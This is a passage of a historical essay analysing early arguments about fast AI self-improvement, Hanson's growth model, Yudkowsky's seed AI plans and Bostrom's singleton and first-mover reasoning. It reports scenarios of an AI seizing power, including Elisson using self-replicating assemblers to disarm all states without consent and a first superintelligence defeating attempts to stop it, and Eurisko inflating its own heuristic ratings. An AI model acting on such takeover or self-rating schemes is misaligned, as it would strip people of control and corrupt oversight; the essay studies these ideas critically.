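On 30 September, less than two weeks after criticizing Yudkowsky's argument, Hanson announced a growth model of his own. In the first abstract, posted under the title *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) wrote that machines able to replace human workers could easily raise growth rates tenfold or more. So he too was predicting extremely fast growth, but for different reasons.

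In the fuller version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson starts from a standard equation:

*Y* = *A* *L*^*α* *K*^*β* *M*^*γ*.

Output *Y* depends on general technology *A*, labor *L*, ordinary computers *M* and all other capital *K*, such as factories and education. The exponents measure how much each input contributes. Hanson's main change is to let labor consist of people plus machines intelligent enough to replace them. Steady growth is then

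growth of output = (growth of *A* + *h* × population growth + *m* × rate at which computers get cheaper) ÷ (1 − *β* − *m*),

where *h* is the weight of human labor and *m* is the weight of the work that computers do.

Hanson set *β* at 0.5 and assumed that technology improves by 1 percent a year, population grows by 1.5 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous rate of decline of about 35 percent a year.

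- **Before intelligent machines**, *h* is 0.25 and *m* is 0.02. Growth is (0.0100 + 0.0038 + 0.0069)/0.48, or 4.3 percent a year, and output doubles every 16 years.
- **After intelligent machines take over human labor**, *h* is 0 and *m* is 0.27. Growth is (0.0100 + 0.0936)/0.23, or 45 percent a year, and output doubles every 18 months.

The jump happens mainly because labor stops being scarce. The human workforce can grow only slowly, but factories can produce as many machine workers as investors will pay for, at ever lower prices. A larger economy then builds more of them. This doesn't require any machine to be smarter than a person.

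The doubling time depends heavily on the assumptions. If customers keep paying for some services because a human provides them, and human labor keeps a weight of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months instead of 18. If all the exponents are 20 percent larger, and general technology improves more slowly so that today's growth rate stays the same, output doubles in less than six months.

This version of the model doesn't support the speed claim as defined at the start, because technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the machines do. Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience of production. In that version, reducing the weight of human labor from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth becomes impossible and output keeps accelerating. A model this sensitive is hard to use for forecasting. Hanson used the fixed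 rate for his main results because he wanted conservative estimates.

The change could come quickly even if machines took over jobs one kind at a time. In one of Hanson's examples, machines go from doing a quarter of all kinds of jobs to three-quarters in four years. Nobody invents machine intelligence on a particular day, so there is no equivalent of the laboratory surprise that Vinge imagined. Human wages could eventually fall as fast as computer prices, perhaps below what a person needs to live. People who kept a constant share of the capital could still become rapidly richer, but those who lived only on wages would not.

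Hanson assumes from the start that the economy contains a huge number of machines. Markets are competitive, everyone faces the same technology and prices, and any investor can buy more machines when they are profitable. The model shows that very fast growth is consistent with many owners and many machines. It can't rule out one project pulling ahead, because no project in it has technology that the others lack. Hanson argued about that question directly with Yudkowsky ten years later.

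### One system or many

By the end of September 1998, Finney and Hanson had publicly doubted that people could know nothing about smarter minds, and Hanson and Sullivan had publicly doubted that greater intelligence or faster computers must bring explosive growth. Some people also raised the link between fast growth and a single system, but it received much less attention.

Dan Clemmensen had argued for it on the same list in May. In *Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans*, Clemmensen (1998) expected the first superintelligence to be one person working closely with a computer. In an early first-mover argument, he said it could improve its computer half so rapidly that there was "no reason to assume" a second would appear before the first took over the world. When another member questioned him, he acknowledged that the speed of the change and the number of minds afterwards were separate choices, and that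 he had spent little time explaining the alternatives.

Clemmensen compared the Internet's computing power to a liquid that is already below its freezing point, and the missing software to a crystal that makes all of it freeze. Such a liquid forms a single crystal only if the first one spreads through it before another forms. His conclusion depends on a similar condition, because a rapid takeover produces a single system only if it finishes before the next competitor arrives, and he gave no estimate of how long that would take.

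In the invited comments, one contributor doubted that a technology such as superintelligent AI would give its first owner control over everyone else, because competing groups would already have done research and built prototypes.

In *List of Zone Barriers*, a message from the September discussion, Bostrom (1998) stated the *singleton thesis*, that a permanent singleton will form fairly soon. He was correcting Yudkowsky, who had associated the idea with an absence of competition. Bostrom replied that a singleton has no external competitors but could allow fierce competition inside itself. His message defined the thesis but did not argue for it. Among the posts that Hanson selected, the thesis appears by name only in a joke by Mitchell Porter, who announced that he had listed the possible outcomes of the Singularity, flipped a coin, and discovered that Bostrom's thesis was correct.

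In November, Bostrom added that a singleton might contain many independent minds, including human ones. A world with millions of machines could therefore be a singleton if one authority governed them all. He contrasted this with Hanson's scenario of a race to colonize space, in which competitors waste resources that a single authority could save.

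## Yudkowsky's seed AI and the turn from an open industry to one private team, 1996 to 2001

On 7 September 1998, a day after discussion of Vinge's ideas began on the Extropians' email list, Yudkowsky (1998) offered the list a design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. The 210-kilobyte document was about half complete, and one of its alternative titles was "The Art of Seed AIs". Over the next three years he turned the design into a plan. At first he wanted a worldwide industry to do most of the work, but later he decided one private team might be enough.

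### Doubling times in 1996

Yudkowsky's earliest argument for fast change, in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, was about hardware. Hanson later criticized the passage in which computing power becomes infinite after four years. The weakest step is in the opening lines, which the blogger Papworth (2005) reproduced in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Yudkowsky wrote that computing speed doubles every two years, then every two years of work, and then every two *subjective* years of work.

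While people do all the research, the statement that chip speeds double every two calendar years and the statement that they double every two subjective years make the same prediction. They differ only when the researchers start to think faster. If AIs do the research and think twice as fast as people, two subjective years take one calendar year, so the second statement predicts that the doubling time halves. Records of past chip speeds support the first statement, but they can't show whether the second is true. It could be false because a chip factory, for example, might take two years to build however fast its designers think.

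In November 1996 another member of the list, Eugene Leitl, denied even that computing power was doubling every two years. He thought it was already close to saturation because memory bandwidth was hardly rising, and he expected a jump when massively parallel machines became common, then a halt at the limits of chip manufacturing until nanotechnology arrived. Leitl was wrong about the timing, since chip makers kept Moore's law going for at least another 18 years. But his remark about memory shows that a computer can improve in one respect while barely changing in another.

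In the opening lines of the essay, AIs become faster without becoming any smarter. Yudkowsky's seed AI was meant to do both.

### What a seed AI can inspect and change

Yudkowsky defined a seed AI as one that "can understand and rewrite its own source code" in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, a notice for the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) expected each redesign of a seed AI to make it better at carrying out the next one.

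In an ordinary AI, programmers can install facts that the AI could never have discovered itself and components that it can't inspect or alter. LessWrong's online reference entry *Seed AI* credits Yudkowsky with the term "seed AI". An earlier version of the entry contrasted seed AI with IBM's Watson and the knowledge base Cyc, because people had to improve those programs by hand.

Access to the code isn't enough. A text editor can open the file that contains its own source code, but nothing in the editor distinguishes an improvement from a mistake. Yudkowsky therefore wanted to give the AI a module for thinking about programs, much as the human brain has a visual cortex for seeing. The module would have to do four things:

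- **Represent:** hold a model of the program's parts.
- **Notice:** detect simple facts about them.
- **Understand:** connect those facts with what each part is for.
- **Invent:** start from a goal and write code that achieves it.

Suppose a program sorts a million names every time someone looks one up. The AI would represent the sorting routine, notice that the list rarely changes between lookups, and understand that the sorting is only there to speed up lookups. It could then invent a version that inserts each new name in the right place as it arrives.

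People have no such module, so Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter. An AI with the module might find programming as easy as people find seeing. This is a reason to expect AI to become good at writing code, but the hard part of improving a mind may be knowing what to write.

Yudkowsky tried to address this in his design for the final AI, which he called Elisson. Its programmers would explain everything to it in a form it could manipulate, from the low-level code to the reasoning behind the whole design. An AI that didn't know why its programmers had included a slow double check might delete it to save time. They would also give Elisson a measure of "better thinking", based on how well a design represents, predicts and manipulates reality. It could then compare possible versions of itself and adopt the better ones.

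### What evolution could not do

Yudkowsky expanded the design in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001). In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he argued that a designer can make improvements that evolution can't. Evolution has no foresight, so a change normally spreads only if it is useful immediately. In his simplified example, five independent genes produce the parts of an eye, and each gene occurs in 20 percent of the population, so only one individual in 3,125 gets a complete eye. A designer who knows what an eye is for can add all five parts at once.

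He also pointed out that most of the human brain evolved before general intelligence existed, so general intelligence played no part in building it. An AI could start with a crude general intelligence, a "complete but imbecilic mind", and use it to help build the rest of itself.

A crude mind helps only if it can do something that its programmers can't do more easily themselves. If people make 99 improvements a year and the AI makes one, doubling the AI's contribution speeds up the project by only 1 percent. The feedback becomes important when the AI does a large share of the work, and until then the project moves at about the speed of its human staff.

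Yudkowsky thought that intelligence had no single essence. He described a mind as many specialized subsystems, arranged in five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. If each subsystem needs a separate invention, progress might be slow. But he also thought the subsystems depended on one another, like the organs of a body. A body fails entirely without a heart, so by analogy, adding the last missing part of a mind might make an enormous difference. His theory therefore gives a reason to expect a long period of preparation, possibly followed by a sudden jump.

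### Eurisko as the best existing example

Yudkowsky saw Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s, as evidence that a program could improve the methods it used to improve things. Yudkowsky called it "the best existing example of a seed AI".

Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to find useful ideas. Lenat stored the heuristics in the same form as the program's other concepts, so Eurisko could apply one heuristic to another. For example, a program of this kind might start with the rule "investigate extreme cases", find that the most extreme cases are usually worthless, and change the rule to "investigate cases close to extremes". The new rule would guide later searches, including searches for better rules.

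The program produced results in fields as different as games and computer chip design. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet for a national tournament of *Traveller*, a space war game, and won. He won again the next year under changed rules. But he said he regularly weeded out the program's bad ideas, and he gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the victory.

Eurisko also had a problem that matters for any AI that rates its own changes. One of its heuristics got a high rating by adding its name to the list of heuristics credited with valuable discoveries, which made the program no better at discovering anything. A seed AI would need a measure of how well it thinks that it couldn't inflate in this way.

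In 2002 Yudkowsky acknowledged that Eurisko's results were controversial and "may have been mildly exaggerated", but he still considered them unprecedented. He thought AI researchers had wrongly treated the program as a failed hypothesis when they could have reused its parts. He guessed that they hadn't because Lenat never released the source code and the design was too complicated to rebuild in an afternoon. In a later online discussion, *Let's reimplement EURISKO*, one participant was glad the code was unpublished, because rebuilding the program might lead to general AI that wasn't friendly.

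In the plan, Yudkowsky counted Eurisko as the only real attempt so far to build an artificial mind. He found this comforting, because it meant that AI's long record of disappointment didn't count against him. But it also left him with only one example, and Hall later cited Eurisko as a learning system that improved for a while and then stalled. Eurisko is good evidence that a program can usefully revise its own heuristics, but poor evidence that it can keep doing so without a person to select the revisions.

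### Where Yudkowsky expected plateaus

Yudkowsky didn't think self-improvement always leads to an explosion. One stage of his plan was a worldwide pool in which AIs would share the heuristics they discovered. He worried that they might find all the easy improvements in the first two days, "after which nothing interesting will happen".

A later stage was a self-optimizing compiler, an idea Yudkowsky credited to Clemmensen. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can execute, and an AI with this ability could rewrite itself to run much faster. Yudkowsky expected superb optimization with perhaps a few new tricks, but not an AI that could do scientific research. Suppose a compiler that removes wasted steps from programs runs on its own code and becomes twice as fast. If it runs on itself again with the same rules, it finds nothing more to remove. To keep improving, it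 needs new rules, and Yudkowsky thought finding these took "a fundamental spark of creativity".

He thought an AI with that spark was very unlikely to stop at human level, for two reasons. Evolution doesn't rewrite itself as a self-modifying AI does, so he saw no reason to expect the AI's progress to level off where evolution's did. And since modern humans are better programmers than Neanderthals, he expected an AI's programming ability to jump sharply around human level.

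The argument from evolution is a good reason not to expect a plateau exactly at human level, but the AI might still level off below it or only slightly above. The Neanderthal comparison adds little, because no Neanderthal had a computer and modern humans needed tens of thousands of years of accumulated knowledge before they wrote any programs. Yudkowsky admitted that he might be wrong. If the AI did stop at human level, he wrote, his group would probably have to announce it publicly and hope for the best.

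Hardware could also delay Elisson. The institute might already have the right computer in its basement, or be able to rent one for a few days for a couple of million dollars. If no existing machine was powerful enough, the researchers would have to wait for a better one. People could foresee that delay, but the AI might advance very quickly once the new machine arrived.

### A mind too complex for any one project

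At the turn of 2000, when Yudkowsky announced *The Plan to Singularity*, he didn't expect his own team to do most of the work. He wrote in the plan that a true mind was "simply too complex to be developed by any one project" with realistic funding. He proposed to get the world's programmers to build most of it:

1. Volunteers would develop Flare, a programming language that made programs easy for an AI to analyze.
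2. Volunteers would also develop Aicore, a free basic architecture for AI, with public source code that anyone could change.
3. Companies would adapt Aicore to ordinary jobs, such as finding bugs or analyzing cash flow, and sell the results.
4. Their profits would pay for better AI, which would learn to understand and optimize its own code.
5. A research project would use the best version of Aicore to build Elisson.

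Yudkowsky compared this to the Web, where a few people designed the protocols and millions of others made the pages. He thought the commercial incentive would be strong because, by his figures, information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States. One full-time developer might attract a thousand volunteers, while a secretive company might get only ten employees.

He also tried to stop anyone from taking control of the technology. Under the license he proposed, a company that built on Aicore couldn't use patents to block the open project. If the board of his institute interfered with the AI, the engineers could take the code and start again elsewhere. He wanted to minimize the power of any board, including one he sat on, and thought the engineers should decide questions about the AI's design.

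This plan would keep rivals close together, because whenever one group published an improvement to Aicore, every other group could have it within days. Companies could still keep their own additions secret, but they would all be building on Aicore.

Yudkowsky thought that the last step, building Elisson, might need a centralized effort, unlike the earlier steps. He described the rest of the plan as a way of building support for that project, or for others if it failed. He had once hoped to run the final AI on computers all over the Internet, but he gave this up largely because it would attract regulation and protest, and proposed to rent a supercomputer quietly instead. Even in the open version of the plan, thousands of AIs would help to prepare for one that would go far beyond them.

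Yudkowsky also wrote that if capable AIs spread through the whole economy, the result could be "nearly as bad as nanotechnology". He deliberately left out the details, so readers can't judge his reasoning.

### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology to destroy the world. Nanotechnology here means building things atom by atom with molecule-sized machines. He predicted that governments and other groups would race to turn it into weapons and that war would follow, with a significant chance that nobody would survive.

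To see which technology would come first, he estimated when each would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others arrived before it.

| Technology | Yudkowsky's estimate |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier |
| AI | 2020 |
| Close links between minds and computers | 2020 |
| Copying human minds into computers | 2040 |

AI was therefore on course to arrive ten years too late. Yudkowsky chose to accelerate it because AI research was comparatively easy to invest in, while copying minds was too far behind to win. His project would have to fit twenty years of progress into ten to finish by 2010, and go four times as fast as the field to finish by 2005, the date he preferred.

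These estimates made 2010 a poor target. Yudkowsky gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by then, so a project that finished that year would have only about an even chance of being ready before nanotechnology. Even 2010 was ambitious by his own schedule, because he expected to need four years to attract a substantial number of users, which would leave six for everything else. He admitted that this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic".

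To decide how much risk the hurry was worth, Yudkowsky proposed multiplying the probability of each future by its value, adding up the results, and choosing the action with the highest total. In his example, one action has a 30 percent chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50 percent chance of leading to a Singularity. For another action, the chances are 20 and 45 percent. The remaining 20 percent for the first action and 35 percent for the second cover futures in which neither has happened yet.

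Suppose a Singularity is worth 1, war is worth 0, and a future with neither is worth *v*. The actions are then worth 0.5 + 0.2*v* and 0.45 + 0.35*v*, so the second, more cautious action is better if *v* is above one-third. Yudkowsky thought ordinary life couldn't last, because people would eventually either destroy themselves or invent better minds. If so, *v* is the chance that better minds still come first. He was pessimistic about that chance, which made him favor speed. But he wrote that he never did such sums and relied on rough comparisons of size.

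The calculation leaves out the danger that the AI destroys the world. If hurrying reduces the risk of war by 20 percentage points but raises the risk of a hostile AI by 20 points, nobody is any safer. Yudkowsky's plan included precautions in the AI's goals, but he wrote that people couldn't risk being "picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". In June 2001, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) treated making the AI benevolent as a separate design problem.

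Yudkowsky also considered what to do if nanotechnology came first. One proposal was to prepare survival stations in space, but he thought the most effective was to design a "brute-force" seed AI in advance and run it on the immensely powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. The AI would make up for its stupidity by searching far more possibilities, as Deep Blue did in chess. But testing whether one design for a mind is better than another is much harder than judging a chess game, which has fixed rules and a clear winner.

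The deadline of 2010 passed without a seed AI or a nanotechnological war.

### How a lead in design becomes physical power

Yudkowsky took his picture of nanotechnology largely from K. Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986), which he misdated to 1984. Drexler described *assemblers*, molecular machines that would follow instructions to place atoms and could therefore build almost anything, including more assemblers. In his example, an assembler takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion assemblers. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they didn't run out of materials first. Drexler also warned that the first state to build assemblers might quickly use them to create a decisive military force.

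This addresses one weakness in the argument that a lead would produce a single dominant system, the gap between capability and control. With assemblers, an AI far ahead in design would need only its designs, one working machine, raw materials and energy, because the machine would build the factory. Suppose assemblers copy themselves once an hour and one project starts a day before another. By the time the second project has its first assembler, the first could have 2^24, or nearly 17 million.

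The same technology makes the speed claim more plausible. An AI that thinks quickly may still have to wait years for better computers if they require new factories, but with assemblers it might get them in days.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, Elisson would need to be able to take over leadership of the effort to reach the Singularity and to create nanotechnology. Yudkowsky thought it would very probably gain both abilities at almost the same time. The institute would have a small laboratory ready, with a microscope that could image single atoms, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. Elisson would use these to develop full nanotechnology in about two days, or a couple of weeks at most.

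If each round of making and testing molecules takes a day, two days allow two rounds. Elisson would have to work out nearly everything in advance from existing knowledge and get it right almost the first time. Yudkowsky said he was no expert on nanotechnology and "could be totally off base". He also complained that he couldn't find an account of the technology's stages or how long each would take. His timetable therefore depends on a step that neither he nor Drexler had worked out in enough detail to estimate in days.

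### At least one transhuman

Yudkowsky's goal required more than the Singularity in Vinge's sense. He wanted "at least one transhuman" powerful enough to avert a catastrophe and lead the way from there. A brilliant AI that nobody listened to would meet Vinge's definition but not Yudkowsky's goal.

Many transhumans could meet the goal together, since "at least one" is a minimum. But Yudkowsky's scenario has only one, Elisson. After Elisson develops assemblers, they spread quietly and multiply for perhaps a few hours, until there are enough to "disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots". An AI that can disarm all states without their consent has far more power than all of them, whether or not it governs anything else.

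Yudkowsky's scenario includes an estimate of how long the first superintelligence would need to take over, which Clemmensen hadn't given. If the AI needs at most two weeks to build assemblers and a few hours to spread them, a rival three weeks behind would arrive too late. Yudkowsky had most of the premises of a first-mover argument, but he used them to explain how to prevent a war, and his scenario mentions no competing AI that Elisson has to beat.

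It also shows how little he relied on the future being unpredictable. He predicted what a smarter mind would do, with estimates in hours and days, up to the point where the planet was safe. He stopped there, writing that people would "find out what's on the other side of dawn". In his advice on publicity, he suggested that introductory articles should cover "the unknowability of intelligence enhancement, but not the positive-feedback effect", because he thought the feedback effect was too shocking for newcomers. He evidently thought a writer could present unpredictability and rapid self-improvement separately.

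### One private team

In May 2000 Yudkowsky finished a new version of his design, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, in which he announced that "The theory of general intelligence has arrived" (Yudkowsky, 2000). Two months later he and the Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute, and he added a note to the plan saying that much of it was obsolete. The institute no longer intended to use open-source development, and an AI industry might be unnecessary. Three stages of a seed AI "designed by a private research team" would replace the long series of technologies.

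Yudkowsky changed plans because he now understood seed AI better and thought building one might take fewer resources than he had expected. He kept the open plan as a fallback in case the problem turned out to be harder. The institute didn't drop every part of that plan, since a project to develop Flare started between 1998 and 2002, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

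At this point, Yudkowsky's development plan became a single project building a single AI from beginning to end. He gave lower cost as his reason and didn't claim that other projects would be unable to catch up. The evidence for the lower cost was thin, because neither he nor anyone else had built a seed AI to test his new theory. Two years later he advised AI researchers to assume that the problem is "always harder and deeper than it looks", even after taking this advice into account.

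Besides changing the budget, working in private changed who had access to the work. Under the open plan, rivals would have had much of the same code as Elisson's builders, and engineers who disagreed with the board could have continued with the public version. A private team could keep its methods to itself, so any lead it gained might last longer. But outsiders would find it harder to check the AI's goals, and engineers who left might have to start again without the code.

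A lower cost would also have helped everyone else. Yudkowsky had estimated that with $100 million to $1 billion the institute should definitely be able to reach the Singularity. If better ideas cut the cost to $5 million, a private team could afford it, but so could every large software company and many rich individuals. Secrecy might keep them from copying his team's design, but they could still find their own, and Yudkowsky doesn't explain in his note why they would find it too late.

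## The first-mover argument in Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2002 to 2006

Yudkowsky's plan for one private team did not explain why other teams would arrive too late. Between 2002 and 2006, he and Bostrom, by then a philosopher at Oxford, each wrote about what would happen if one mind started improving itself before any other. Their work contains the *first-mover argument*, that the first AI to rapidly improve itself gains a lead that no rival can close.

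For fast improvement to lead to a single AI, the first AI must become able to stop its rivals before any of them gains the same ability, and it must choose to stop them.

### One upload that leaves everyone behind

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) surveyed the ways humanity could go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential. The paper's clearest first-mover argument is about an *upload*, a human mind copied from a brain into a computer.

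1. Engineers make the upload more intelligent, for example by running it faster or giving it more computing power.
2. At some point it can work out how to make itself smarter, and each new version is better at this than the last.
3. If this runaway is sudden, one upload could become superhuman while everybody else is still at roughly human level.
4. Its superiority may give it correspondingly great power, because it could rapidly invent new technologies.
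5. If it wants to prevent other people from uploading, it might succeed.

The third step connects speed to a single winner, but Bostrom doesn't say how sudden the runaway would have to be. That depends on how soon the second upload follows the first. If a laboratory uploads twenty volunteers in the same week, they start almost level, and a runaway that takes a year wouldn't necessarily put one of them far ahead. His wording is suitably cautious, with "could", "may well" and "might" at the important points.

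Bostrom gave less argument for his claims about AI. He ranked sudden routes to extinction roughly by probability and put badly programmed superintelligence fourth. In his example, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He wrote that this could happen "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". He also thought a small group that controlled the first superintelligence might impose its values on the world, provided that the machine arose suddenly and became powerful enough to take over. He was right to separate these conditions, since a machine could arise suddenly and still be unable to defeat an army.

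In another of the paper's examples, a laboratory develops the first of Drexler's assemblers, but its lead will be short. Most of the research behind the assembler is in the open literature, so other laboratories will soon have their own. Bostrom wanted a coalition of states to restrict the technology, by force if necessary, and didn't expect the leading laboratory to keep control by itself. He didn't discuss whether published AI research would shorten the first superintelligence's lead in the same way.

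### The "unrivalled" superintelligence of 2003

The following year, Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take "a matter of days rather than years", because reaching human level appears much harder than going from there to superintelligence. He gave no support for this comparison, and it doesn't by itself imply that the step would take only days. If the first stage takes fifty years and the second is only 1 percent as long, the second still lasts six months.

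Later in the paper he wrote that the first superintelligence would "quite possibly" be "unrivalled" and able to defeat any attempt to stop it from achieving its main goal. His reasons were that it would plan better than people and would develop powerful technologies, probably including weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power.

In both reasons, Bostrom compares the machine with human beings and their governments. A second superintelligence would also plan well and invent weapons, so the first would be unrivalled only if it acted before the second existed. A transition of a few days would make that more likely, but Bostrom didn't give this as a reason for calling the machine unrivalled. In this paper he argued that the first machine would have power over people and assumed that a fast transition would leave it without a rival machine.

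He also wrote that artificial minds could quickly exist in great numbers, because an additional copy of an AI would cost almost nothing once the hardware was available. But he added that efficiency might favor putting all the computing power into one super-intellect.

Whether copies count as rivals depends on who controls them. Ten thousand copies that pursue the same goal could act as one agency, much as Good had imagined linked machines doing. But if a departing employee sells one copy to a competitor, who gives it a different goal, the leader may lose its advantage as soon as the file is transferred.

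Bostrom thought people should be wary of predicting superintelligence from the history of other technologies, or of expecting machines to have human motives. This is a mild form of the unpredictability claim. He still named eight technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop, and he argued that a machine with a clear main goal would try to keep that goal. Someone who knew the goal could therefore predict quite a lot about the machine's behavior.

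### Reasons for a singleton that don't require AI

Bostrom had used the word "singleton" since 1998, and he set out his reasons for expecting one in a short note, *What is a Singleton?* (2006). He wrote that a singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control major features of its territory, such as taxation. The *singleton hypothesis* is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. Bostrom thought this "more likely true than not".

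Several of his reasons have nothing to do with fast self-improvement:

- **History.** People have organized themselves on ever larger scales, from bands of hunter-gatherers to city-states, nations and international organizations. If the trend continues, it ends with one organization.
- **Problems that need coordination.** Independent powers may be unable to avoid arms races, or Hanson's wasteful race to colonize space. Support for a singleton could grow as these problems become more obvious, especially after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations both came out of world wars.
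- **Shared values.** All advanced cultures might come to accept essentially the same goals, or a moral code might spread everywhere because people who follow it favor others who do.

A singleton could form in any of these ways over several centuries, without a technological leader. The historical trend is weaker evidence than it looks. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, largely because empires broke up. International organizations also multiplied during this period, so whether the world became more centralized depends on whether we count organizations that have no power to give orders. Bostrom also noted that some technologies, such as cryptography, could make a centralized singleton harder to establish.

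Bostrom gives another reason in the appendix to the 2002 paper, based on competition among machine minds and uploads that reproduce almost instantly. "Hobbyists", his term for minds that spend resources on things people value but that bring no economic return, would grow more slowly than minds that reinvest everything. If the two groups start equal, and the hobbyists grow by 9 percent a year while their competitors grow by 10 percent, the hobbyists have only about 1 percent of the total after five centuries. They are still far richer than when they started, but their competitors may take what they have if nobody enforces property rights.

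Bostrom thought that only a singleton might be able to prevent this, for example by taxing minds that have no hobbies. Without one, any society that declined to tax them would outgrow the others. In this argument, very fast change produces many competitors, which is a reason to want a singleton. Bostrom left open whether one would form.

Bostrom also made a brief first-mover argument in the 2006 note. He wrote that a singleton is plausible if one agency gains a "decisive lead" through a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology, because it could then use its superiority to stop others from catching up. The simple arithmetic of leads doesn't account for a leader actively holding its rivals back. But a lead is decisive only if it is large enough to let the leader do this, and Bostrom didn't explain why fast self-improvement would produce such a lead. A country thirty years ahead in a slowly improving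 technology might also have a decisive lead.

Bostrom saw such a lead as both a danger and a route to a singleton. A state or a small elite could use the lead to seize enormous resources, whereas a singleton formed beforehand might share the benefits more fairly.

### The nuclear pile

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) gave much more detailed reasons for expecting a sudden change. He completed a draft of the paper in August 2006 for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited and Oxford University Press published in 2008. He wrote that he knew of no major works on the subject to cite.

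Yudkowsky began his argument that AI could improve quickly by distinguishing between improving one's knowledge and improving one's mind. Discoveries help people make further discoveries, but the human brain is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. An AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the thinking. He therefore expected the feedback from one improvement to the next to be much stronger in an AI, and thought an AI might make a huge jump in intelligence after crossing some threshold.

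Yudkowsky modeled the threshold on the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. The team built a pile of uranium and graphite in which each fission caused, on average, *k* further fissions. The chain dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1.

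Yudkowsky asked readers to compare an AI in which each self-improvement triggers, on average, 1.0006 further improvements with one in which it triggers 0.9994. The table shows the average number of new improvements that result from a single initial improvement at each of many steps.

| Steps | *k* = 1.0006 | *k* = 0.9994 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 0.55 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 403 | 0.002 |

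The two AIs differ by about a tenth of a percent at the start, but after 10,000 steps one produces more than 100,000 times as many improvements as the other. Fermi's team added material to the pile slowly and steadily, but the pile's behavior still changed abruptly. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks steady research can only produce steady results.

Growth above the threshold isn't necessarily fast, because its speed depends on how long each step takes as well as on the multiplication factor *k*. At *k* = 1.0006, the number of improvements doubles about every 1,155 steps. In Fermi's pile an average step took about a tenth of a second, so the intensity doubled roughly every two minutes. If each step in an AI's self-improvement took a day, a doubling would take more than three years. Yudkowsky pointed out that the pile was controllable only because a small share of the neutrons arrived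 about ten seconds late. Without them, the same *k* could have doubled the intensity every tenth of a second.

An AI below the threshold might also become very capable. At *k* = 0.9994, one improvement leads to about 1,667 improvements in total. If each makes the AI 0.1 percent better, the final AI is about five times as good as the original, and if each makes it 1 percent better, about 16 million times as good. So although the threshold determines whether improvement can continue without outside help, the effect of that improvement depends on the size of each gain.

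Researchers might also see the threshold coming. Human engineers would keep supplying new ideas, and an AI would turn each one into about a hundred improvements at a *k* of 0.99 and about a thousand at 0.999. Similarly, when Fermi's team withdrew a control rod in stages, the radiation rose and leveled off higher each time. Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach the threshold between its 56th and 57th layers, and he announced the decisive adjustment before the team made it. Yudkowsky didn't expect such a warning for AI because nobody had a comparable theory. But the analogy supports the idea that people can predict a sudden change if they have the right theory.

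The history of the nuclear chain reaction also offers little support for a single winner. Fermi's pile did not prevent others from building reactors. The Soviet Union started its own in December 1946 and tested a bomb in 1949, although the United States had been the only nuclear power for four years. Anyone who argues that the first AI would prevent rivals has to explain how it differs from the first reactor.

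### Slow research and a fast AI

Because AI research had been slow, many people doubted that AI would ever improve quickly. Yudkowsky replied that they were confusing the speed of research with the speed of what it produces. Physicists needed years to build a nuclear pile, but once it worked, the reaction ran at the speed of neutrons. Transistors are likewise much faster than human neurons.

Given this distinction, slow research does not imply a slow AI. A program that took ten years to write may finish its work in a second, but it may also run for a month, so the distinction alone is no reason to expect a fast AI.

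The two cases also differ in an important way, because an AI that improves itself is doing AI research, whereas a nuclear chain reaction doesn't involve doing physics research. The slowness of human research is therefore some evidence about how quickly the AI will improve. As with Vinge's faster minds, the strength of that evidence depends on how much of that slowness comes from waiting for experiments.

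### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky also thought people overestimate the gap between ordinary and exceptional human ability that an AI has to cross. The word "intelligence" makes them think of differences between people. But all humans have nearly the same kind of brain, and the whole range from "village idiot" to Einstein "fits into a small dot on the range from amoeba to human".

Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose intelligence rises steadily past that of mice and chimpanzees. Until it reaches the human range, people consider it stupid because it can't talk fluently or write a scientific paper. Then it crosses that narrow range in perhaps a month. If the full rise takes a hundred years and the human range is a thousandth of it, the crossing takes about five weeks.

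Yudkowsky called this exact scenario implausible, mainly because he expected self-improvement to speed up, not continue at a constant rate. The argument explains why observers might be surprised even if nothing unusual happened inside the machine. It doesn't require the AI to improve itself, so it supports a rapid passage through the human range more than it supports the speed claim, which is about AI improving AI.

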